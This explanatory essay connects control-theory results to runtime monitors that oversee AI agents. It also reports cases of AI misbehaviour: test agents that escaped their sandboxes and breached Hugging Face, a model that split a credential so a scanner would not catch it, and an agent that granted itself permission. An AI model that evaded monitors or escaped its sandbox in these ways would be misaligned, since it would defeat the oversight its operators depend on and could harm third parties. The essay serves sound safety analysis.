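Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that work from error. Control engineers have a separate result for these, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states it informally as "a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics" that generate the signals it has to track.

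Cruise control on a long, steady climb illustrates the idea. Suppose the controller sets the throttle in proportion to the error in speed. The car needs extra throttle to climb, but the controller gives it only while the car is too slow, so the car stays a little too slow. Engineers fix this with an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. Once the speed is right, the error is zero, so the total stops changing and keeps supplying the extra throttle. With no error coming in, the integrator stays constant, as the slope does. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle, a linear controller of this kind would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

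Wonham's general version applies to a deterministic system that moves in steps. His main theorem assumes that the whole system, from any starting state, settles into a regime driven by the outside world, and that regulation in that regime is perfect. It also assumes that the controller works by error feedback, so its next state depends only on its present one while the error is zero, and that the controller's states carry enough information to tell the states of the outside world apart. Under these assumptions, the controller's own movement from state to state is a faithful copy of the outside world's. The controller gets no new information while the error is zero but must still keep up with a changing world, so it has to generate the pattern of change itself.

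In a companion result, error feedback is a conclusion rather than an assumption. The controller must have both error feedback and an internal model if regulation stays perfect when the parameters of the outside world, the controller and the plant (the thing under control) vary widely enough.

This appears to contradict Ashby's argument that an error-controlled regulator cannot be perfect, but the two concern different kinds of disturbance. Ashby allowed for disturbances that arrive without warning, whereas Wonham treated the outside world as a closed mechanism whose present state determines its next one. Once a controller is tracking that mechanism exactly, it needs no further information about it. A nightly backup that grows by the same amount each day fits this description fairly well, but an unexpected court order doesn't, unless the agent can copy the mechanism that produces lawsuits.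 Wonham describes the principle as capturing only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

### Models in the eye of an observer

Artificial-life researchers have built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model, which is a problem for the claim that every good regulator must have one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accommodate those machines by redefining what it means to have a model. Their definition requires that an observer can assign beliefs to the regulator's internal states, and that those beliefs change as a reasoner's would given the same inputs.

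Their definition of regulation no longer uses entropy. Instead, an observer chooses which combined states of agent and environment count as acceptable, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combined states that the system never leaves once inside. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that internal state.

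Suppose the backup agent has one bit of memory, which records whether it has successfully restored the newest copy of the payroll. While the bit is off, the agent tries to restore that copy and deletes nothing. If the restore works, the agent turns the bit on and may then delete older copies. The disk is in the good set as long as at least one payroll copy works, so the agent keeps it there if one worked at the start and nothing else alters the disk during the run. An observer can interpret "off" as the belief that at least one copy works and "on" as the belief that the newest one does. Under this interpretation, a successful restore changes the agent's belief as it would change a careful person's.

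Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator in this sense exactly when it can be interpreted this way. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not require optimality, simplicity or a complete view of the state, but their proof covers only deterministic systems in discrete time. The drawback is that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who could have chosen a different good set and regulating set.

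Some of the resulting models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and therefore one belief, which never changes. A storage service that refuses every deletion has a similarly trivial model. A detective who eliminates suspects has a nontrivial one, because the detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

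They also distinguish their theorem from related work on the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the principle to the cognitive-science idea of agents with beliefs, but its version requires the controller to observe the plant completely. Few embodied agents can do that, and an agent that learns about its environment by reading directory listings can't either.

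### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from competence at many tasks instead of success at regulation. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This definition is demanding because someone with such a model could simulate the environment.

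The agent receives goals made of steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or either-or combinations of such sequences. It can handle goals of up to n steps, and for each of these its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.

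The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to know the chance p that a test restore works. They set a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then have at most k successes in the next hundred tests, or press button B and then have more than k. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome, so it presses B when k is small and A when k is large. If it switches at about k = 90, the questioner can infer that p is about 0.9 without access to the agent's internals.

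The error in the estimate p̂ has a limit:

```
|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For an agent with no shortfall on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a transition with a true probability of 0.9 is at most 0.042. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to 0.06. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore have learned the transition probabilities well if it can handle long enough goals.

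The same formula is much less reassuring about rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the limit on the flawless agent's error is 0.0045, more than four times that probability, so even an estimate of zero would be well within it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a finite horizon or some shortfall need not learn every low-probability transition. Safety often depends on those transitions, such as the month when the backup software fails quietly.

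The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. The backup disk does not meet this condition, because once the agent has deleted the last good copy of the payroll, no sequence of actions brings it back. The theorem could still describe the reversible parts of the agent's work, but it does not guarantee that the agent knows anything about irreversible mistakes.

A second theorem in the paper covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even partial information about the size of a transition probability from the choices of an optimal myopic agent. A controller therefore needs a world model only when its goals take several steps.

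They also tested the extraction on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal length, as the formula would predict. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, though a 20-state environment is much simpler than a firm's computer systems.

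*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin over every either-or choice and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that for deterministic agents, goals with two alternatives are enough, so the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

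In his extension to partly hidden environments, the goals still refer to the real state even when the agent cannot see it, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the best strategy after the first choice is to move at random until the required events have happened, which works only because there is no penalty for delay. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent whose observations were always identical could be optimal without knowing any of the true probabilities. The backup agent's instructions concern the real disk, but its developers may have trained and graded it on what appeared in the transcript.

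Richens and colleagues think their theorem could help people oversee agents. People often cannot model a complicated environment as well as the agent that works in it, but the theorem suggests that they could extract the agent's model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. The researchers leave methods that would work at scale to future research. The theorem establishes only that the agent's choices contain the information in this model, so the agent might not use that information to plan.

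### The argument premise by premise

Applied to safety, the argument that Chin and colleagues draw from the 1970 theorem needs at least five premises:

1. *A safe controller keeps the essential variables in bounds whatever disturbance arrives.* This is a definition and needs no theorem. It matches the good set in Virgo and colleagues better than the minimum entropy in Conant and Ashby, since a safe outcome may vary within its bounds.
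2. *To do this, the controller must respond differently to different states.* None of the results establishes this in general. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator responds in one way to each state, which allows one response to all of them. The premise is true when no single response is safe everywhere, as on the original backup disk, and false once the tape store is available.
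3. *A controller that responds correctly to different states acts as if it had estimated the state.* Wentworth and *A Generalization* support this for optimal regulators without needless variation. Virgo and colleagues support a version for every deterministic regulator that meets their definition, but there the estimate is an observer's interpretation.
4. *A controller that acts this way contains a model.* Wentworth's two-stage result supports this for a regulator with costly memory and varied future tasks. Wonham supports it for perfect regulation by error feedback against a predictable source. Richens and colleagues support it for agents that can reach many long goals in an environment where nothing is irreversible, and Cifuentes extends this to some agents that act at random or see only part of the state.
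5. *The model includes everything that could push an essential variable out of bounds.* No result here supports this. Richens and colleagues allow an agent to miss rare transitions, and Wonham's controller copies only the source of the signals it already handles.

Whether a safe controller must model its environment therefore depends on the controller's job. An agent that prunes disks, restores systems and answers lawyers' requests probably models much of its environment, although the model may omit the rare failure that matters most. The argument fails at the second premise for a storage service that blocks deletions for thirty days. The service can protect every recent copy without any information about its contents, but it cannot free space for tonight's backup.

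## Safety: what a monitor can enforce without modelling everything

A monitor can be more selective than a service that refuses every deletion and still need far less information than the agent. Suppose the firm keeps a list of verified copies, meaning copies that someone has restored to a spare machine. It puts a monitor in front of the deletion tool that allows a deletion only if the same system will still have a verified copy afterwards. To apply this rule, the monitor only needs to check whether another verified copy of that system exists.

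The rule "Never delete the last verified copy" doesn't protect a system that has no verified copies, so an agent could delete every copy the firm has for that system. A stricter rule would block all deletions for that system until someone verifies a copy.

### Telling apart only what needs different verdicts

The agent has to tell apart eight kinds of situation, but for this rule the monitor sorts deletion calls into only two groups. Expired, corrupt and duplicate copies all get the same verdict as long as another verified copy exists, so the monitor doesn't need to distinguish them.

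The rule works even when nobody has noticed a failure. In the month when the backup software produced useless files, none would have passed a restore test, so none would have joined the list. The monitor would have kept protecting the last copy that worked, without any information about the backup software. The rule doesn't protect files under legal hold, which would take a second rule and a second fact, whether the file is on the legal department's list.

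Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for when a monitor has enough information:

```
obs(τ) = obs(τ′)  ⟹  b(τ) = b(τ′)
```

For a history τ, obs(τ) is what the monitor receives and b(τ) is the correct verdict. Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the correct verdict exactly when any two possible histories τ and τ′ that look the same to it, so that obs(τ) = obs(τ′), also need the same verdict, so that b(τ) = b(τ′). If two histories looked the same but needed different verdicts, the monitor would have to be wrong about one of them. Otherwise, it can give each observation the verdict that all its histories share. The condition doesn't involve the number of states in the environment.

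A monitor that receives only the directory listing fails the condition, because the listing doesn't show whether the newer copies work, and the verdict on deleting an old copy depends on that. The monitor could still block every such deletion, which would be safe but would sometimes block a harmless one. The agent can't refuse every such deletion, because its job is to free up space.

Leaving information out can cause less obvious errors. If the monitor's record of an approval omits the task it was for, approval for one task will pass as approval for another. Ferrando also describes a rule under which an approval is valid for a limited number of events. If someone filters out routine events to save effort, old approvals look more recent than they are.

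Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested how a monitor performs without memory of earlier calls, using a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations and handles casualty records. One rule, similar to the backup rule, forbids the agent to purge the last replica of a record without a recent authorisation. A monitor that judged each call in isolation couldn't tell whether another replica survived or whether anyone had given permission. It missed six of nine attacks and refused three of nine legitimate runs. A monitor that combined locations, the order and timing of events, and the content of text fields stopped all nine attacks and refused no legitimate runs. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, and they acknowledge that this makes the result look better.

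### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such monitors since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. His concern was shared computers, where programs belonging to different users ran alongside data that not all of them were allowed to read. A reference monitor checks each access, and it has to meet three requirements:

- The system consults it on every access, with no way round.
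- The programs it checks cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The first requirement is hard to meet because an agent can destroy a backup without calling the deletion tool, for example by overwriting the file or setting its retention period to zero. Kekatos and colleagues found this kind of gap in their own system. Three of the tools that could place a record somewhere skipped the location check, so an agent could put casualty data on a forbidden computer without breaking any rule. They fixed the gap and added a test that tries every such tool. They concluded that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools and that correct rules don't guarantee it.

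An agent can also tamper with the evidence the monitor relies on. In the same simulation, the agent could use the operation that grants permission to release a record. It granted itself permission, and the timing rule accepted this. The backup monitor would have the same weakness if the agent could write to the list of verified copies. Kekatos and colleagues now record who issued each permission and ignore any that the agent issued.

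The backup rule easily meets the third requirement, since it takes a few lines of code and a list. A language model acting as the judge does not meet it, because nobody can check all of its possible verdicts.

### What watching and halting can achieve

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows at a definite step of a run. An example is "No deletion leaves a system without a verified copy", since any violation can be traced to a particular deletion. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties.

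The proof depends on the fact that such a monitor must decide at each step whether to halt the run or let it continue, using only the run so far. Halting rules out every possible continuation, so the monitor may halt only if the next step would make the run unacceptable whatever came later. If a requirement can be broken without any particular step breaking it, the monitor never reaches a point where it should halt.

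"The agent eventually frees enough space" is what computer scientists call a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. However long the agent has spent listing files, it could still free the space later, so no step breaks the requirement. Halting the agent wouldn't help, since a halted agent frees nothing.

A requirement that the disk eventually have room technically becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. If the deadline is midnight, a monitor can detect any violation then. But it still can't enforce the requirement, because it can't stop time from passing. So although a monitor can enforce only safety properties in this way, it can't enforce all of them.

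Schneider's result also excludes requirements that depend on comparing runs. Whether a confidential file influenced the agent's final report depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information.

Most monitors for agents block a single call and let the run continue, rather than halting it. Ferrando points out that this requires separating attempts from completed effects. Suppose the agent tries to delete the last verified copy of the payroll and the monitor blocks it. If the monitor enforces "the agent never attempts such a deletion", the attempt is a violation that nothing can undo, so the monitor would also block every later call, including harmless ones. If it tracks completed effects instead, it checks only whether the pending call is acceptable given what has happened to the disk. The monitor should still log the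 failed attempt.

### One call through the monitor

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that current monitors of this type follow. The monitor keeps a record *s* of whatever the policy depends on. A function Δ predicts the next record from the current one and a tool call, and a test Π returns "allow" or "block" for any record.

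For the backup disk, *s* could be a table of the verified copies of each system. When the agent calls the tool to delete Sunday's payroll copy, the cycle runs as follows:

1. *Intercept.* The monitor holds the call before the deletion tool runs.
2. *Evaluate.* It computes s′ = Δ(s, call), which is the same table without Sunday's copy. It then applies Π to check whether payroll still has a verified copy in s′.
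3. *Commit or discard.* If the answer is "allow", the tool runs and s′ becomes the current record. If it is "block", the tool doesn't run, the record stays as it was, and the monitor sends the agent a reason, such as "last verified copy of payroll", so that it can try something else.

The function Δ is a small model. It predicts what an action will do, so it is a model in a stronger sense than in Conant and Ashby's theorem, where a model only maps states to responses. The monitor therefore still needs a model, but only of a table of copies, while the agent has to deal with the whole disk.

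Even a small model can be wrong. Suppose Monday's copy is a partial backup that depends on Sunday's. A Δ that removes only the named copy will predict that payroll still has Monday's verified copy after Sunday's is deleted, so the monitor will allow a deletion that leaves Monday's copy unusable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes the same problem in physical systems, where a command can have different consequences in different states, so the command alone doesn't show whether it is acceptable. The monitor's record may also no longer match the disk if the tool fails partway through, unless the monitor reads the disk again.

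Ferrando proves that a monitor of this kind prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the monitor.
- Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the monitor judges each call against the actual state.
- The monitor rejects every call that would have an unsafe effect.
- A rejected call never takes effect, and neither does a call for which the monitor has crashed or run out of time.

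The proof is by induction. The run starts in a safe state, a blocked call leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed call leads to another safe state, so every state the run reaches is safe. The proof applies to any environment, provided that the conditions hold.

Each condition can fail on a real disk. If two agents each ask to delete a different one of the last two payroll copies, and the monitor checks both requests before either deletion happens, it will allow both. The fourth condition requires the monitor to fail closed, so that a crash blocks every call. A firm that doesn't want its work to stop whenever the monitor crashes may prefer one that fails open and lets calls through unchecked, but the firm then loses the guarantee.

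### When the one fact is uncertain

Restore tests can pass a damaged copy. Suppose a test misses one damaged copy in ten. Running it twice on the same copy doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of a miss to one in a hundred, because whatever caused the first miss may cause a second.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a monitor that estimates the risk of a leak without assuming that its possible causes are independent. In their example, an agent uses software to remove confidential details from one file, merges it with a second and emails the result outside the company. The first file has a 90 per cent chance of being sensitive, the software fails 10 per cent of the time, and the second file has a 20 per cent chance of being sensitive. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2 per cent. The monitor instead takes the worst case, in which the software fails only when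 the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the risk is 10 + 20 = 30 per cent. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30 per cent or more, the email would be allowed under the first calculation but blocked under the second.

Computing the worst case exactly takes too long for a live monitor, so their monitor computes an upper bound on it. If the bound is below the company's limit, the true risk is too. Because the bound can be higher than the true risk, the monitor sometimes blocks calls whose risk was acceptable. The guarantee assumes that the failure rates are right and that an attacker can't influence them.

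### A simple controller in reserve

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Skipping a deletion is usually safe, but if the monitor keeps blocking the backup agent's deletions until midnight, the disk will be full when tonight's backup starts. The problem is more obvious in robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, so it may need to move to a lower-risk position first.

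The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control systems, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that performs less well but is reliable and thoroughly understood. The complex controller normally runs the system. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the range of states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. The safety argument rests on the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be as unpredictable as a language model.

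On the backup disk, the simple controller could be a script that deletes only exact duplicates of verified copies. Suppose it frees 100 gigabytes an hour, tonight's backup needs 600 gigabytes at midnight, and the disk has 200 free. The script needs four hours to free the other 400, so the switch must hand over to it by 8 p.m. The disk must also hold at least 400 gigabytes of such duplicates. Otherwise, the script can't meet the deadline however early it starts, and someone has to be told.

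Unlike a monitor alone, this arrangement can make something good happen, because it includes a controller. That controller needs its own small model of how fast the disk fills and how fast the script can clear it. The arrangement also sacrifices some usefulness, because the script leaves expired and corrupt copies where they are, and a cautious switch will sometimes interrupt an agent that would have finished on time.

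### Giving the monitor less to handle

A firm can also restrict what the agent can do, which reduces the variety of disturbances that reach the monitor. Each restriction makes the agent less useful in some way.

| Restriction | On the backup disk | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can delete only in the folder of copies past their retention date | Corrupt copies and duplicates elsewhere keep taking up room |
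| Isolation | The agent's computer has no internet connection | The agent can't download a repair tool or read the backup software's manual |
| Rate limit | At most 20 deletions an hour | Deleting 250 copies takes twelve and a half hours |
| Reversible actions | Deleted copies stay in a recycling area for 30 days | They free no room tonight, unless the firm pays for storage elsewhere |

The restrictions protect against different harms. A rate limit reduces the damage from a repeated mistake, because someone may notice after 20 deletions instead of 250. It doesn't protect the only good copy of the payroll if the agent deletes that first. A recycling area does protect that copy, but it can't take back a confidential file that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

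Kekatos and colleagues measured the effects of enforcement in 400 simulated evacuations. They used a scripted planner that knew how long each journey took but didn't know the rules on sharing records. Without a monitor, the planner delivered the casualty's record every time but broke the rules in 77 per cent of runs. Adding a monitor prevented all rule violations and reduced deliveries to 85 per cent. In all 60 runs without a delivery, no permitted hospital was within reach, so delivering the record would have broken a rule. Enforcement otherwise usually added little work, with a median of two extra tool calls.

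The scripted planner could handle a refusal, but a real agent may not be able to. When the researchers replaced the planner with a small language model, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary run, compared with 2.4 per run in which an attacker had planted instructions. Most of the refused calls were therefore probably harmless, although there were only twelve runs of each kind.

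### Harms that no rule over states describes

A monitor can enforce only what someone has written as a rule, and many of the things people want from an agent are hard to write down. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and observe that goals such as using tools safely or escalating appropriately are incomplete, depend on context and play out over time, unlike the input and output requirements of ordinary software.

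Suppose the administrator writes "clear out the old payroll stuff", meaning some leftover test files. The agent takes this to mean the payroll backups from previous years and deletes all but the newest. Every deletion leaves a verified copy, so the monitor allows them all, and the firm finds out a year later that it can't answer a tax inspector's questions. The harm came from a misunderstanding, which a table of verified copies doesn't record. The robot survey similarly notes that dependable control can't establish whether a goal was appropriate or authorised.

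One reply is that a rule can often limit the damage without referring to intent. Kekatos and colleagues give an example from the law of war. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition while showing its protective emblem is misusing the emblem, but whether this is the more serious offence of perfidy depends on intent. Their monitor can't establish intent, so it blocks the flight based on the aircraft's emblem, cargo and position, which it can check. The backup firm could similarly require one verified copy per year, or hold large deletions in the recycling area until the administrator confirms them. Either rule would have saved the payroll history, whatever the agent had understood.

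The reply works only where the harm shows up in something the monitor can check, and where someone thought of the rule beforehand. A firm that had never considered tax inspections would probably not have written the rule about years. For an agent that answers customers' letters, the worst mistakes may lie entirely in the wording. Kekatos and colleagues check text against a fixed list of words, and they acknowledge that an attacker could get past this check by rephrasing. In these cases a person or another model has to judge the meaning, and that judgement doesn't come with the guarantee that a simple rule provides. These limits on what a monitor can do aren't a reason to give up the protection that simple rules offer.

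### When an assumption about the environment is false

The more serious objection is that every restriction depends on assumptions about the environment. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days is a good safeguard unless the storage service empties it early when the disk is nearly full, which is when the agent would be deleting the most files. Mirto and colleagues note that ordinary software testing assumes stable operating conditions, whereas agents depend on outside services, changing data and other people's reactions.

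An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on one such assumption. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. On 8 July, agents reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to their test problems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

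In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. The agents obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Booth added that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

The failed assumption was that agents could get nothing except software packages from a shared service inside OpenAI's network. Some tasks required agents to install packages, and OpenAI didn't want the sandboxes to contact the internet for them, so the service, which had internet access, fetched them instead. The sandboxes' isolation depended on that assumption, which was false because the service had flaws nobody knew about. The service also let agents that were supposed to work separately exchange messages. In Ferrando's terms,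 effects could reach the outside world without passing through an effective check, so the first condition of the proof didn't hold.

OpenAI's technical report describes these controls as a balance between security and utility, based on how the company understood the threat at the time. A critic quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, argued for a stricter design, in which agents would ask an outside operator for packages and the operator would put them in a read-only location. He also asked why the sandboxes had any way out, since high-security tests often use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The stricter design depends on fewer assumptions, but an agent that needs an unexpected package has to wait for the operator to supply it.

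Restrictions are still useful even though their assumptions can fail, because an assumption such as "this service only delivers packages" is at least specific enough to test and to monitor for signs that it is false. There were such signs in this case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

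A second safeguard can also catch what the first one lets through. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate comes from the company itself, which by then knew what to look for.

OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. It says this brought significant costs and delays to its research. The new network controls are meant to ensure that a single compromised sandbox or service isn't enough to reach the internet. Safety then no longer requires a particular service to have no flaws. It only requires that two safeguards don't fail together. The second safeguard adds less protection if the same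 flaw can defeat both, as with the restore test run twice on the same copy.

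## Information: what a monitor has to be shown

Two safeguards can also fail together because neither receives the fact that would reveal the problem. Suppose the backup agent asks to delete Sunday's copy of the payroll, and the only other copy is Monday's, which the backup software may have written incorrectly. The directory listing doesn't show whether Monday's copy works, so even a very capable monitor can't tell from it whether to allow the deletion.

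Information theory calls this limit the data-processing inequality. If a monitor's verdict V depends on the world W only through the monitor's input X, then:

```
I(W; V) ≤ I(W; X)
```

I(W; X), the mutual information between the world and the input, is how much the input reduces uncertainty about the world on average. Processing the input can lose information about the world but can't add any. If the software is as likely to have failed as to have worked, the monitor needs one bit to decide about Sunday's copy, and the listing provides none. If the software fails one night in a hundred, a monitor that always allows the deletion will be right 99 times in 100, but it will miss every case where the firm loses its payroll.

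Background knowledge, for example that backup software often fails after an update, can improve the monitor's guess. But to find out whether Monday's file works, the monitor needs the result of an attempt to open it.

### The same judge with and without the source

The inequality doesn't show how much worse a monitor does when an input is missing. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* for judges, language models that read another model's output and report errors in it. They used seven public benchmarks, covering tasks such as summarising news, translating, answering questions and following instructions. In each comparison, they gave the same judge the same instructions, either with the material the output had to respect, such as the source article ("informed"), or without it ("blind").

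In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, because it read like ordinary caution. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed to one that listed a price range per square foot.

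The cleanest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The lowest score with the document was 0.19 above the highest score without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

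Blind judges also raised many false alarms. Without seeing the article, one judge of news summaries flagged 93 per cent of the wrong sentences but also 80 per cent of the correct ones. When it was shown the article, it flagged only 31 per cent of the correct sentences, though it found slightly fewer of the errors. A monitor that behaved like the blind judge would interrupt an agent so often that people would probably switch the monitor off.

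Giving the judge the source didn't always help. On summaries of long documents, its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because it couldn't make use of so much text. On two sets of translations out of English, the judge did worse with the source than without it.

### Which material, and how much of it

Extra material can mislead a judge. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when given a source that belonged to a different question, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Giving the judge a news article improved its precision (the share of flagged errors that are real), but adding a correct summary written by a person wiped out 82 per cent of that gain. This is probably because two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge flagged true sentences that the reference summary omitted.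 A reference answer did help when a question had only one right answer.

In one test, the judge found almost as many errors when it saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim (90.8 per cent) as when it saw the whole source (92.7 per cent). Those sentences made up 11 per cent of the source. However, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

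For the backup monitor, one restore-test result could similarly be more useful than hundreds of directory listings. But selecting the right tenth may be harder for an agent's transcript than for a news article. In an article, the sentence that contradicts a summary's claim usually concerns the same people and events, so a program can find it by comparing the wording. That method could miss the tool result that undermines "remaining copies verified", which may be hundreds of calls earlier and contain no mention of verification.

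### Acting on an uninformed report

Kumar and colleagues then gave the judge's report to the model that had written the output and told it to revise. A program or an answer key, not another judge, scored the results. The table shows the share of instructions satisfied, questions answered correctly and arithmetic problems solved after one revision. The judge was the same throughout.

| What the writing model received | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
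|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before revision) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| A blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| An informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| The scoring program's own verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The fall from 84 to 70 per cent happened because the model tried to repair things that were already right. With the blind judge's report, it fixed 90 unmet constraints and broke 331 that it had satisfied. With only an instruction to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. On a smaller set of responses, each further round of blind feedback lowered the share of satisfied constraints, which fell from 85 to 68 per cent after three rounds.

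The blind judge in that test didn't see the user's instructions, so it had less information than most real monitors have. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed constraints, as if these were in a separate policy document. The share of satisfied constraints still fell by 8 percentage points. A monitor that reads the administrator's request but not the firm's retention policy is in much the same position.

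On the arithmetic task, a bare instruction to revise did the most damage, and even the informed judge made the results slightly worse. A second informed judge, from another developer, improved results on all three tasks. Reliable feedback therefore requires both the right input and a judge that uses it well.

The theory behind the study did less well than its main finding. Kumar and colleagues treat a blind judge as an error-controlled regulator in Ashby's sense, and they derived many of their predictions from his work. Of 81 testable clauses they ran, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions failed. They recorded their predictions in a private repository, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. All three researchers work at the company Hosho, which is another reason to want an outside replication.

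The benchmarks tested judges of text, not monitors of agents. The data-processing inequality applies to both, so an agent monitor that lacks a necessary fact will also make mistakes. The size of the effect could be quite different, because the source in the benchmarks is fixed and complete, whereas an agent keeps changing its environment and its transcript may omit the test that would settle the question.

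### Four things an agent monitor can see

A monitor can examine an agent's individual actions, the whole transcript, the state of the environment, the model's written reasoning, or a combination of these. Each shows something the others may leave out.

| Input | What it could show on the backup disk | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | The agent is about to delete Sunday's payroll copy | The agent deleted the other payroll copies an hour ago |
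| The whole transcript | The agent has deleted every other payroll copy | Another program has since damaged Sunday's copy |
| The state of the environment | Sunday's copy is the only one that opens | The administrator asked the agent to remove the payroll system |
| Written reasoning | The agent thinks a newer copy works because of its size | Anything the agent didn't write down |

The state of the environment is the most direct evidence of harm. The monitor with a list of verified copies relied on it, and so did the scoring program in the revision experiments, whose verdicts helped more on all three tasks than the same judge's reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a sabotage test that works the same way. The agent works on simulated copies of company services, and a program inspects them afterwards for a forbidden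 change. Inspecting the environment is easier in a test, because the testers chose the forbidden change and know where to look. Someone monitoring an agent with access to a firm's email and files would have to decide in advance which of a huge number of facts to check.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

Many safeguards for agents check one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how this failed with a model that could work on its own for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation server. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into disguised pieces and reassembled it when its program ran, so the scanner never received it whole.

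The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. This evidence was in the transcript, but the scanner was only meant to recognise credentials. OpenAI concluded that a monitor also has to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to.

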